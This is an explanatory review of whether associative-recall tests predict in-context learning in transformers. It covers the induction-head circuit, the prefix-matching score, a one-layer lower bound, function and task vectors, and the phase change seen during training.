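# Associative recall as a predictor of in-context learning in transformers

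## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Associative recall is the ability to retrieve what followed a cue earlier in a text when the cue appears again. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a text that begins "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries for the rest of your days!" and later runs "Hakuna Matata means no". Even a reader who has never encountered the phrase can supply the next word, because "worries" followed "no" the first time. Some language models do this much better than others, and many researchers hold that a model's skill at it predicts how well the model learns from its prompt more generally.

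The claim matters most to people who design new kinds of language model. Training a large model is expensive, while testing recall in a tiny one is cheap, and *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) gives low cost as a reason for the test's popularity. If the test predicts how well a large model will learn in context, designers can use it to drop a bad idea before paying for a large training run, but if it doesn't, they may drop a good idea.

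### Tokens, loss, layers and heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one twentieth gives about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is also better.

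Most of the models in question are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic function as moving information from one token's position to another's. A transformer therefore needs its heads to recall an earlier pairing. Researchers usually credit the induction head, which, with help from a head in an earlier layer, finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

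### Associative recall as a test

The idea is much older than language models. Arora and colleagues trace it to psychological accounts of human memory and to early neural networks, including one that John Hopfield proposed in 1982 to retrieve a stored item from its content. Graves and colleagues in 2014 and Ba and colleagues in 2016 used an artificial version of the task to test new recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

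*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example of the artificial task. The model sees the sequence a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a and must answer 2. The pairings change from one sequence to the next, so the model can't rely on pairings memorised in training and must find the answer in the context. Later work often uses a harder variant, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with many pairs and many questions in one sequence.

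In ordinary text, it is less clear what counts as recall. When Arora and colleagues look for recall in real documents, they count only exact repetitions of a pair of tokens, and they acknowledge that this misses some cases. Their example is a passage about someone who finds an iPhone beyond their budget and buys an Android phone instead. A model that later predicts the word "cheaper" has also retrieved something from the context, though no pair of tokens has repeated. The claim that recall predicts in-context learning is informative only if "recall" means something close to the literal task. If it covers every use of earlier text, the claim is trivially true because recall and in-context learning are then the same thing.

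### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement at a task or a prediction that comes from using the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it, and treating them as the same has caused a lot of confusion in the later literature.

One measure of in-context learning is the token-loss difference. Later tokens in a document are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more text to go on, and the size of the improvement indicates how much the model uses that text. Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th, averaged over many documents. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4, so the model gives the later tokens about one and a half times as much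 probability (e to the power 0.4 is 1.49). Olsson and colleagues write the subtraction in both orders; with the early loss first, a larger number means more benefit from context. They describe the choice of positions as somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

A second model with losses of 2.3 and 1.9 also scores 0.4 on this measure, although it predicts every part of the text better. Olsson and colleagues are aware of this, and suspect that reducing an already low loss by a fixed amount is harder and may involve additional mechanisms.

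The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions that a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain five English words with their French translations, then a sixth word to translate. If the model translates the sixth word correctly in 130 of 200 such prompts, its few-shot accuracy is 65 per cent. Part of that score reflects knowledge the model already had. If the same model scores 50 per cent with no examples (the zero-shot condition), the examples added 15 points, and only those 15 points reflect learning from the prompt. Readers cannot separate prior knowledge from learning in studies that report only few-shot accuracy.

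Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but conceded that it cannot isolate particular behaviours. They expected it to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks, though this is not guaranteed. Ordinary documents often repeat names and phrases, so a model that is good at copying them will do well on the token-loss difference, but may still fail to work out from five examples what to do with a sixth.

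Few-shot tasks differ in how much a model can achieve by copying from the prompt. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. For example, the prompt might contain the sentence "The meeting is in Oslo" and the question "Where is the meeting?" In an abstractive task, the model has to produce the answer itself. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then gives Peru, the model can infer from the examples which relation is wanted, but "Lima" has to come from its weights. An attention head that only looks up earlier pairings could answer the question about Oslo but would be of no direct use for Peru. Classification falls between the two. When classifying reviews, for example, the labels "positive" and "negative" usually appear in the examples, but choosing between them depends on understanding the new review.

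### How the wording changed

The claim began with Elhage and colleagues, who analyzed attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They concluded that induction heads "can explain in-context learning in these small models" and left larger models to a later paper.

In that paper, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers as well. They called the evidence "preliminary and indirect", and rated it strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference throughout, and added a few examples of specific tasks as illustration.

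Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis was about induction heads, which are components inside a model. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper in which Fu and colleagues introduced the H3 architecture, restated it as a claim about test performance, saying that Olsson and colleagues "argue that the ability to solve (variants of) these tasks accounts for the majority" of in-context learning in transformers. The change is easy to miss because an induction head is the natural way for a transformer to pass the test. It matters because *Hungry Hungry Hippos* is about state space models, which carry information forward in a running memory and can answer recall questions without attention heads.

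*Mamba* (2023), which presents another attention-free model of this family, completes the change by using "Induction Heads" as the name of a task, which it calls "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability of LLMs". After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model solves the task perfectly, even on sequences of more than a million tokens. Because it has no attention heads, it does this without induction heads in the sense of Olsson and colleagues.

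Later papers most closely echo the formulation in *Zoology*. Arora and colleagues write that prior work argues a model's recall ability is "predictive of in-context learning quality", and they credit Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues. *Zoology*'s appendix says more cautiously that several works have argued that in-context learning is due "at least in part" to the recall capabilities of attention. The appendix wording is closer to the content of the two earlier papers, neither of which set out to rank finished models by a recall score and check the ranking against their in-context learning.

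Papers from 2025 stay fairly close to this. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) says that a model's capacity for recall "can reflect its effectiveness in learning from context", and that this is why recall became a standard benchmark for new designs. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, say only that the task requires abilities that "correlate with models' capacity for in-context learning". But *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* describes recall as a "reasoning benchmark". It also credits the artificial task to Olsson and colleagues, although Graves and colleagues were using one some eight years before them.

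By 2026, some versions of the claim no longer mentioned in-context learning. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDN*, call MQAR "highly predictive of language modeling performance". Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, write that recall has been found to "strongly correlate with language modeling performance". Both papers cite *Zoology*, in which Arora and colleagues measured how much of the difference in loss between attention and rival designs falls on tokens that require recall. This breaks down the gap in loss rather than correlating recall with performance across models. They also reported that older artificial recall tests had failed to predict recall in real text, since the rival designs passed those tests perfectly but still lagged on real text. MQAR was their attempt to avoid this problem.

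Huang and colleagues' own results seem to conflict with the broad wording. At 400 million parameters (individual weights), their new model has a perplexity of 31.51 on Wikipedia text, which is better than the 32.80 of a transformer trained on the same data. But the transformer does better on six tasks that require retrieving information from the prompt, averaging 30.42 per cent against the new model's 26.76. These tasks test the ability on real text that MQAR is meant to represent, though they are not MQAR itself.

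### Three readings of "predicts"

The verb in these sentences can bear at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The claim can mean that recall and in-context learning appear together as a model trains. Researchers test this by saving copies of the model throughout training and measuring both abilities in each copy. The claim is wrong in this sense if in-context learning appears well before recall, or keeps improving long after recall has levelled off. The test is more precise when the copies are closely spaced, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had only about 15 for each of their large models. Even if the two abilities appeared at exactly the same time, the timing wouldn't explain why. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the decisive event might be the model learning to make its layers work together, which would allow induction heads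 and many other mechanisms to form at once.

"Predicts" can also be shorthand for the causal claim that the circuits which perform recall produce in-context learning. The direct test of this claim is ablation, which means switching off the circuit in a trained model and seeing which abilities the model loses. The test needs a control, because damage to any part of a network may hurt performance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) compares setting the output of all induction heads to zero with doing the same to an equal number of other heads chosen at random. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a model of 3 billion stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the random heads reduced performance little or not at all.

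Artificial sequences suit induction heads well, so a result on ordinary tasks is stronger evidence for the general claim. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, switched off a small share of the induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. On language tasks, few-shot performance dropped close to the zero-shot level, meaning the worked examples barely helped anymore. Ablation shows what a trained model relies on, but a model that had to do without the circuit from the start might have learned to use the examples another way. Researchers can test that possibility only by intervening in training, through the data or the architecture.

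In the third meaning, which is the one a model designer needs, models with higher recall scores are also better at in-context learning. Establishing this requires measuring both quantities in many models. The comparison should hold size and training data fixed, because larger and longer-trained models tend to be better at most things, which makes almost any two scores rise together. Both quantities also have to vary across the models. The token-loss difference is therefore a poor measure of in-context learning for this comparison, because Olsson and colleagues found it to be about 0.4 nats across models of very different sizes, as long as they had more than one layer.

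Fu and colleagues' results are a minimal example of such a comparison, though they measured general language modelling rather than in-context learning. They tested two-layer models of four designs on recall, and trained 12-layer models of the same designs on web text.

| Design | Recall accuracy, two layers (%) | Perplexity on web text, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 78.0 | 24.0 |
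| H3 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The two designs that solve the recall task are clearly better language models than the two that fall short. Of the latter two, S4D recalls more than the other but predicts text less well. Four designs are too few to settle much, but the pattern is plausible for a test that detects a serious deficiency and is of little use for finer distinctions.

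The causal reading can be true even if the ranking reading is false. For example, ten transformers might all score 100 per cent on a recall test and have few-shot accuracies ranging from 40 to 80 per cent, which all drop to chance when their induction heads are removed. They would all need their recall circuits, but nobody could tell from their recall scores which was best.

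## How attention heads copy from the context and encode a task

Each attention head in a transformer works much like a lookup in a table with one row for every position in the text so far. The model keeps a list of numbers at each position, and every layer adds its results to that list. A head computes three more lists from it, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what would be relevant at the current position. The head compares it with the key at each position and copies the value from positions where the two match.

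To get a match score, the head multiplies the current query and another position's key entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention:

share of attention from position i to position j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and the sum runs over every position m up to and including i. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large share. The head multiplies each position's value by that position's share, adds up the results and writes the total into the list at position i.

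Because of the exponential, a position whose score is several points above the rest takes nearly all the attention, and the lookup is almost exact. When the scores are close together, the head returns a blend. The head always returns something, because the shares add up to one. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads with no match available attend to the first token of the text, which has little effect on the prediction.

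Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. Induction heads depend on this separation to select a token because of what came before it and then copy the token itself.

### The induction circuit step by step

Suppose a model has read "vex lum pod kri vex", where each invented word is one token. The word after the first "vex" was "lum", so a model that recalls the pairing will predict "lum" next. The circuit that does this needs two heads in different layers.

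In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. It selects the position by its place in the text, regardless of its content. Afterwards, the list at "lum" records that the current token is "lum" and the previous one was "vex". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes a minimal version with a single head in each of two layers. In that version, the previous-token head re-encodes what it copies so that later layers can distinguish a "vex" one position earlier from a "vex" at the current position.

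At the second "vex", the induction head in the later layer computes its query from the current token and its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote. Only the record at "lum" contains "vex", so only that position matches. Its match score is 6 and the other four positions score 0, which gives the following attention shares.

| Position | Token | Token on record as previous | Match score | Share of attention |
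|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vex | none | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | lum | vex | 6 | 99% |
| 3 | pod | lum | 0 | 0.25% |
| 4 | kri | pod | 0 | 0.25% |
| 5 | vex | kri | 0 | 0.25% |

The share of attention on "lum" is e^6/(e^6 + 4), or about 403/407, which is 99 per cent. In a longer text with 1,000 positions and one match, the same score of 6 would give the match only 29 per cent of the attention, and a score of about 11.5 would be needed to reach 99 per cent again.

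Finally, the head copies the value at position 2, which encodes "lum" itself, and its output raises the logit of "lum". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 4 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 55, which would raise a probability of 1 per cent to about 36 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of the keys of another. In the two-layer model they studied, it was the only significant interaction between heads in different layers, and it linked one first-layer head to several in the second layer. When they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places, although knowledge of ordinary language could not have helped.

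Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more demanding test in a comment included in the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact one-token matches, or to the first token when there was no match, preserved about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 per cent. The simple account therefore explains most of what an induction head does in a very small model, but about a quarter of the head's contribution comes from something else.

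### The prefix-matching score

Large models are much harder to reverse-engineer, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues require that, on a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and that its output raises that token's logit.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a compact formula, which they take from earlier work by Nanda and Bloom. The test sequence consists of s random tokens followed by the first s − 1 of them again:

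prefix-matching score = (1 / (s − 1)) × Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1), with i running from 1 to s − 1

A(s + i, i + 1) is the head's attention from position s + i to position i + 1. The token at position s + i repeats the token at position i, so a perfect induction head attends to position i + 1. In the sequence "vex lum pod vex lum", s is 3, and the score averages the attention from position 4 to position 2 and from position 5 to position 3. If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

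Because the test uses random tokens, some heads that perform induction only for particular tokens would fail it. Bietti and colleagues trained small models on sequences in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence, but the successor changed between sequences. The induction head worked only for the trigger characters if those characters stayed the same throughout training, but it became active on every repeated character if the triggers varied. The model therefore needed sufficiently varied data to learn the general rule of copying whatever followed a token's earlier occurrence.

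A high prefix-matching score does not guarantee that a head copies. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. They also found that models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that have high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads make the token they attend to less likely.

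The score also can't be used to tell which circuit produced the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In this circuit, an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head adds one to that position and attends to the result. Both circuits would produce the same attention pattern and the same score.

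### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

The choice of "lum" depends on the token before it. But in a model with one attention layer, the key at "lum" is computed only from "lum" and its position, so it would be the same whether "vex", "kri" or any other token came before. Olsson and colleagues point out that a head can use the preceding token only if a head in an earlier layer has already written information about it at the position of "lum".

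One-layer models can still copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied tokens. These heads raise the probability of an earlier word when it is generally plausible after the current one. That helps with familiar words but not with "vex", because the model hasn't learned which words tend to follow it.

Bietti and colleagues tested whether transformers could predict the token that follows a trigger already seen in the sequence. Two-layer models did so with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were fixed and 95 per cent when they varied, while one-layer models reached about 55 per cent. One-layer models might still be able to do the task, since training can fail to find a solution that exists.

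Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit that holds however the model is trained. If a one-layer transformer solves the task for every sequence of length n, then

heads × dimension × bits of precision ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

where the dimension is the length of the lists of numbers that the heads work with, the bits of precision say how finely the model stores each number, and C is a constant. The required size therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, even with an alphabet of only three symbols.

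The proof turns the task into a communication problem. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds a number between 1 and k. Alice can send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in the string. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, the message must be at least k bits long. Sanford and colleagues build a sequence in which a symbol from Bob precedes each of Alice's bits. The symbol is a question mark before the bit Bob needs and a zero before every other bit. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that recalls what followed the earlier one outputs the bit Bob needs.

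In a single attention layer, the output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions, so Alice and Bob can each calculate the part that comes from their own symbols. For every head, Alice sends Bob the weighted average of the values at her positions, together with their total weight. Bob combines this with his own part and reads off the answer. The message's length is proportional to heads × dimension × bits of precision. If a small enough layer could solve the task, the message would be shorter than k bits, which is impossible. The argument doesn't work for a second layer, because by then a previous-token head has written Bob's symbols into the positions of Alice's bits, and Alice can't calculate her part without knowing what Bob holds.

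If the vocabulary is no larger than the length of the text, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough for a two-layer model, and its bits of precision need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Doubling the length adds a constant number of bits for the two-layer model but doubles the minimum for a one-layer model.

The theorem holds for any positional encoding and any processing after the attention layer, but it assumes that each key and value depends only on the token at that position and on the position itself. It therefore does not apply to a layer whose keys also include the preceding token. The theorem also concerns perfect performance on every possible sequence, so it does not exclude a model that is usually right on ordinary text.

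The bound is fairly weak at realistic sizes. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of about 147,000, well above a text length of 2,000 tokens, so the inequality holds easily unless C is very small. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that such bounds limit heads, dimension and precision only in combination, so they cannot show that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. The practical case for a second layer rests more on the composition argument and on the failure of trained one-layer models.

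### From exact to approximate matching

Olsson and colleagues write the exact induction rule as [A][B] ... [A] → [B], and suggest that large models also follow a fuzzy version in which the earlier A and B only resemble the present ones. Their larger hypothesis depends on the fuzzy version, because an induction circuit that can only repeat exact pairs would not explain much of in-context learning.

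A prompt might contain three labelled sentences. "The soup was wonderful" and "A delightful evening" are labelled "foo", and "The train was filthy" is labelled "bar". The new sentence is "What a lovely garden". If a head compares it with each example and gets similarity scores of 2, 2 and 0, the two "foo" labels together receive 2e²/(2e² + 1) of the attention, or about 94 per cent, and "bar" receives the remaining 6 per cent. If the head copies labels in proportion to its attention, the model will answer "foo".

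The procedure gives the new sentence a sensible label even though it shares no content word with any example. The procedure works like a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by the known cases closest to it. Such methods generally improve with more cases, which would explain why extra examples in a prompt help. If the labels are replaced with numbers, the same weighted average becomes a simple form of regression. The step from recall to learning then looks small, since the head does the same thing in both cases and only the contents of its queries and keys differ.

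However, this argument depends on the two pleasant sentences getting high scores and the unpleasant one getting a low score, and the attention formula doesn't explain how that happens. "The soup was cold" resembles "The soup was wonderful" in subject but differs from it in sentiment. The task determines whether subject or sentiment matters, so earlier layers must represent the sentences in a way that brings out the right one. The position of each label must also carry information about the whole sentence before it, which is more than a previous-token head supplies.

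A head that only weighs similarity is also sensitive to the number of examples. If the prompt contained 15 unrelated "bar" examples instead of one, each with a score of 0, the share for "foo" would fall from 94 per cent to just under half.

Olsson and colleagues supported the fuzzy version with examples of individual heads. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored high on prefix matching and, in a passage given in English, French and German, attended to the word whose translation came next. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the label marked which of four types the line belonged to, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

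These cases make the hypothesis plausible, but Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the examples by hand, and a head that attends to the right line may still contribute little to the answer. They also could not trace the circuits behind these heads, because nobody could yet analyse well the other layers that large models have between their attention layers. Whether fuzzy matching accounts for most in-context learning remained unproved.

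Gao and Gao (2026) provide much more direct evidence in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels where they match. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as, in effect, induction heads that match on class.

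In the model Qwen3-4B, the keys at the label positions held the class of the example sentence and the values held the label, as a fuzzy induction circuit would require. The evidence comes from moving parts of the model's internal state between pairs of nearly identical prompts. Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and transferring only the values at the label positions, in nine layers, reproduced 86 per cent of that effect. Keeping the labels but replacing one example sentence with one of the opposite class reduced the model's preference for the right label by 2.87 nats, of which the keys at the label positions accounted for 2.35. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats.

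The full mechanism is more complicated than the three-example calculation. The lookup happens only when there is a signal that some label has appeared more than once. Without that signal, the reading heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. About two dozen other heads counteract a tendency to repeat the most recent label. The reading heads accounted for only about 60 per cent of the effect of changing the class.

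The result strongly supports fuzzy matching for this kind of task, but the task is narrow. Gao and Gao's prompts had at most 12 examples, and the models mostly had to choose between two labels using familiar distinctions, such as positive and negative sentiment or food and animals. The models could already tell the classes apart, and learned from the prompt which label went with which class. The reading heads have the design of induction heads, but they are not necessarily the same heads that repeat random tokens.

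### Function vectors

Looking up labels cannot explain success on abstractive tasks, where the prompt does not contain the answer. Experiments by two groups in 2023 suggest a mechanism that might explain it, in which the model condenses the examples into a representation of the task and later layers apply that representation to the new input.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this representation. They used prompts that each contained several examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over these prompts. Because the example words vary between prompts but the task does not, the average mostly loses the particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common.

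They then shuffled the labels, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and ran the model again. This time they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

function-vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

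If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's score over many prompts and tasks. They then selected the ten highest-scoring of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs for that task.

To test the vector, they added it to the model's internal state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including translating English words into French and naming countries' capitals.

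| Model | No examples, without → with vector (%) | Shuffled labels, without → with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 5.5 → 57.5 | 39.1 → 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 6.7 → 57.1 | 32.5 → 90.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2 → 83.8 | 52.3 → 96.5 |

The results without examples are more striking because the prompt contains no answers to copy. However, Todd and colleagues included only questions that the model could answer when given ten ordinary examples. The 57.5 per cent for GPT-J is therefore the share of those questions that it answered correctly with the vector and no examples, and its accuracy on all questions could be lower.

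The vector even worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X in 0.3 per cent of cases. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 67.7 per cent. Adding a vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in subsequent layers rather than containing the answer itself.

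Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion without singling out heads. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy query, took its whole internal state at the final arrow after an intermediate layer, and inserted that state into a prompt containing only a new query. Over 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while the same models without examples or the inserted state reached 10 to 20 per cent.

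Hendel and colleagues also tested the vector against conflicting examples. They gave a model examples in which each letter led to the next letter of the alphabet, but inserted the vector for converting letters to capitals. The model followed the vector in 77 per cent of cases. Their tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and they say they cannot explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

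A single vector does not work for every task. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) repeated the insertion with a knowledge task and a categorisation task. With vectors from three or more examples, the model did as well on the knowledge task as it did with real examples. Its accuracy on the categorisation task stayed near 50 per cent, the level of guessing. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like one representative example. One example is enough to identify a familiar relation such as country and capital, but it shows only one label of a categorisation task.

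Gao and Gao's results fit this division, since their models stored the class and label of each example at separate positions and retrieved them at the end. Models probably use a compact task representation when the examples indicate a task they can already do, and a lookup when the prompt contains an arbitrary mapping. The experiments cover too few tasks to establish with confidence when models use each method.

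Attention patterns alone will not distinguish a lookup from a task vector. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of Gemma-2 2B, starts from a minimal circuit in which information flows from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs to the end of the prompt. Both mechanisms could use that route. The heads Todd and colleagues identified attend mainly to the example outputs, much as induction heads would, but some of them do not show the induction pattern on other repeated text.

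In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, taking the top 2 per cent of heads by each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. The two scores are still related. In most of the models, function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score. Switching off one group can therefore remove some of the other mechanism too, which complicates ablation experiments.

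### Copying words instead of tokens

Translation is an intermediate case between literal copying and encoding a task. To translate a word from the prompt, the model must retrieve its meaning, but copying its tokens would give the wrong answer. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" don't even have the same number of tokens.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that appear to retrieve whole words. They used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may read as "w", "ax" and "wing". Each test prompt contained a string of random tokens, then such a word, then the same string again. At the last token of the repeated string, they measured how much each head's output raised the probability of the word's second token, "ax". An ordinary induction head promotes only the next token, "w", so a head that already promotes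 "ax" is probably carrying the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. They tend to attend to the last token of a word, where the model usually stores the word's meaning, while token induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy. The two groups overlapped little. The researchers concluded that models have two parallel routes for copying, which they compared to theories that human readers either sound out a word or recognise it whole. Their ablations support this. Removing concept heads made models worse at translation, while removing token heads made them worse at copying nonsense and led them to paraphrase sentences they were meant to repeat.

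In a further experiment, concept heads carried the meaning of the word to translate, while function-vector heads carried the language to translate it into. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, it produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the second prompt's word into English instead of Russian.

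Concept heads and function-vector heads are not completely separate, since in both Llama models the same head had the highest concept score and the highest function-vector score. But the experiment shows how retrieval from the context and a representation of the task can jointly produce a single answer. A test with random tokens would not detect that concept heads retrieve meaning or that function-vector heads determine the language of the answer.

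## Recall and in-context learning appearing together during training

Olsson and colleagues tested their hypothesis about induction heads by following 34 transformers through training. At successive points, they measured how much each model gained from its context and how strongly its attention heads showed induction. They also switched off individual heads in the smaller models, more than 50,000 times in all.

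Most of the models were small, with one to six layers. Half of the small designs had only attention layers, and the rest also had multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers in an ordinary transformer that process each position separately. Six larger models, all with MLPs, ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A final group had an altered architecture that makes induction easier.

### An abrupt change early in training

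In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose suddenly. It was below 0.15 nats at first, climbed to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. In the small models the rise came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Before the rise, the loss stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, so extra context hardly helped. Afterwards, the loss kept falling as the text grew longer.

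Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The training loss also fell faster for a short time, leaving a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattens steadily. A bump of that size is unusual because the curve averages over so many predictions that learning to do arithmetic, for example, would barely show.

One-layer models had no bump in their loss curves, formed no induction heads and never gained much from additional context. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that it has become a standard reference point for research on abilities that appear abruptly.

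Olsson and colleagues looked for outside causes and found nothing scheduled in the training settings that would explain the timing of the change, although the learning rate of the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The same change appeared in small models trained only on books. But models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so their results are less independent than the number of models suggests.

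To find out which predictions had changed, the researchers compared the models before and after the window on the opening of a Harry Potter book. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times and consists of four tokens, ending in "leys". The models became much better at predicting "leys" from the earlier occurrences. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears. "Mrs" has occurred twice by then, both times before "Dursley", so the models now predict the "D" of "Dursley" again.

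The new mistake is better evidence of copying than the improvement is, because almost any kind of learning could make "leys" easier to predict, but a rule that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence would produce this particular error. This is only one passage, and Olsson and colleagues present it as an illustration.

### Moving the change with smeared keys

If induction heads cause the rise in the token-loss difference, then making them easier to form should bring the rise forward. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the attention layer so that its keys include the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. They call these smeared keys:

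new key at position j = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and kⱼ₋₁ is the key one position earlier. Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 1, the head has ordinary keys. When it is near 0, the key at "lum" in "vex lum pod kri vex" is almost entirely the key of "vex", so a query for "vex" will find "lum" without a previous-token head.

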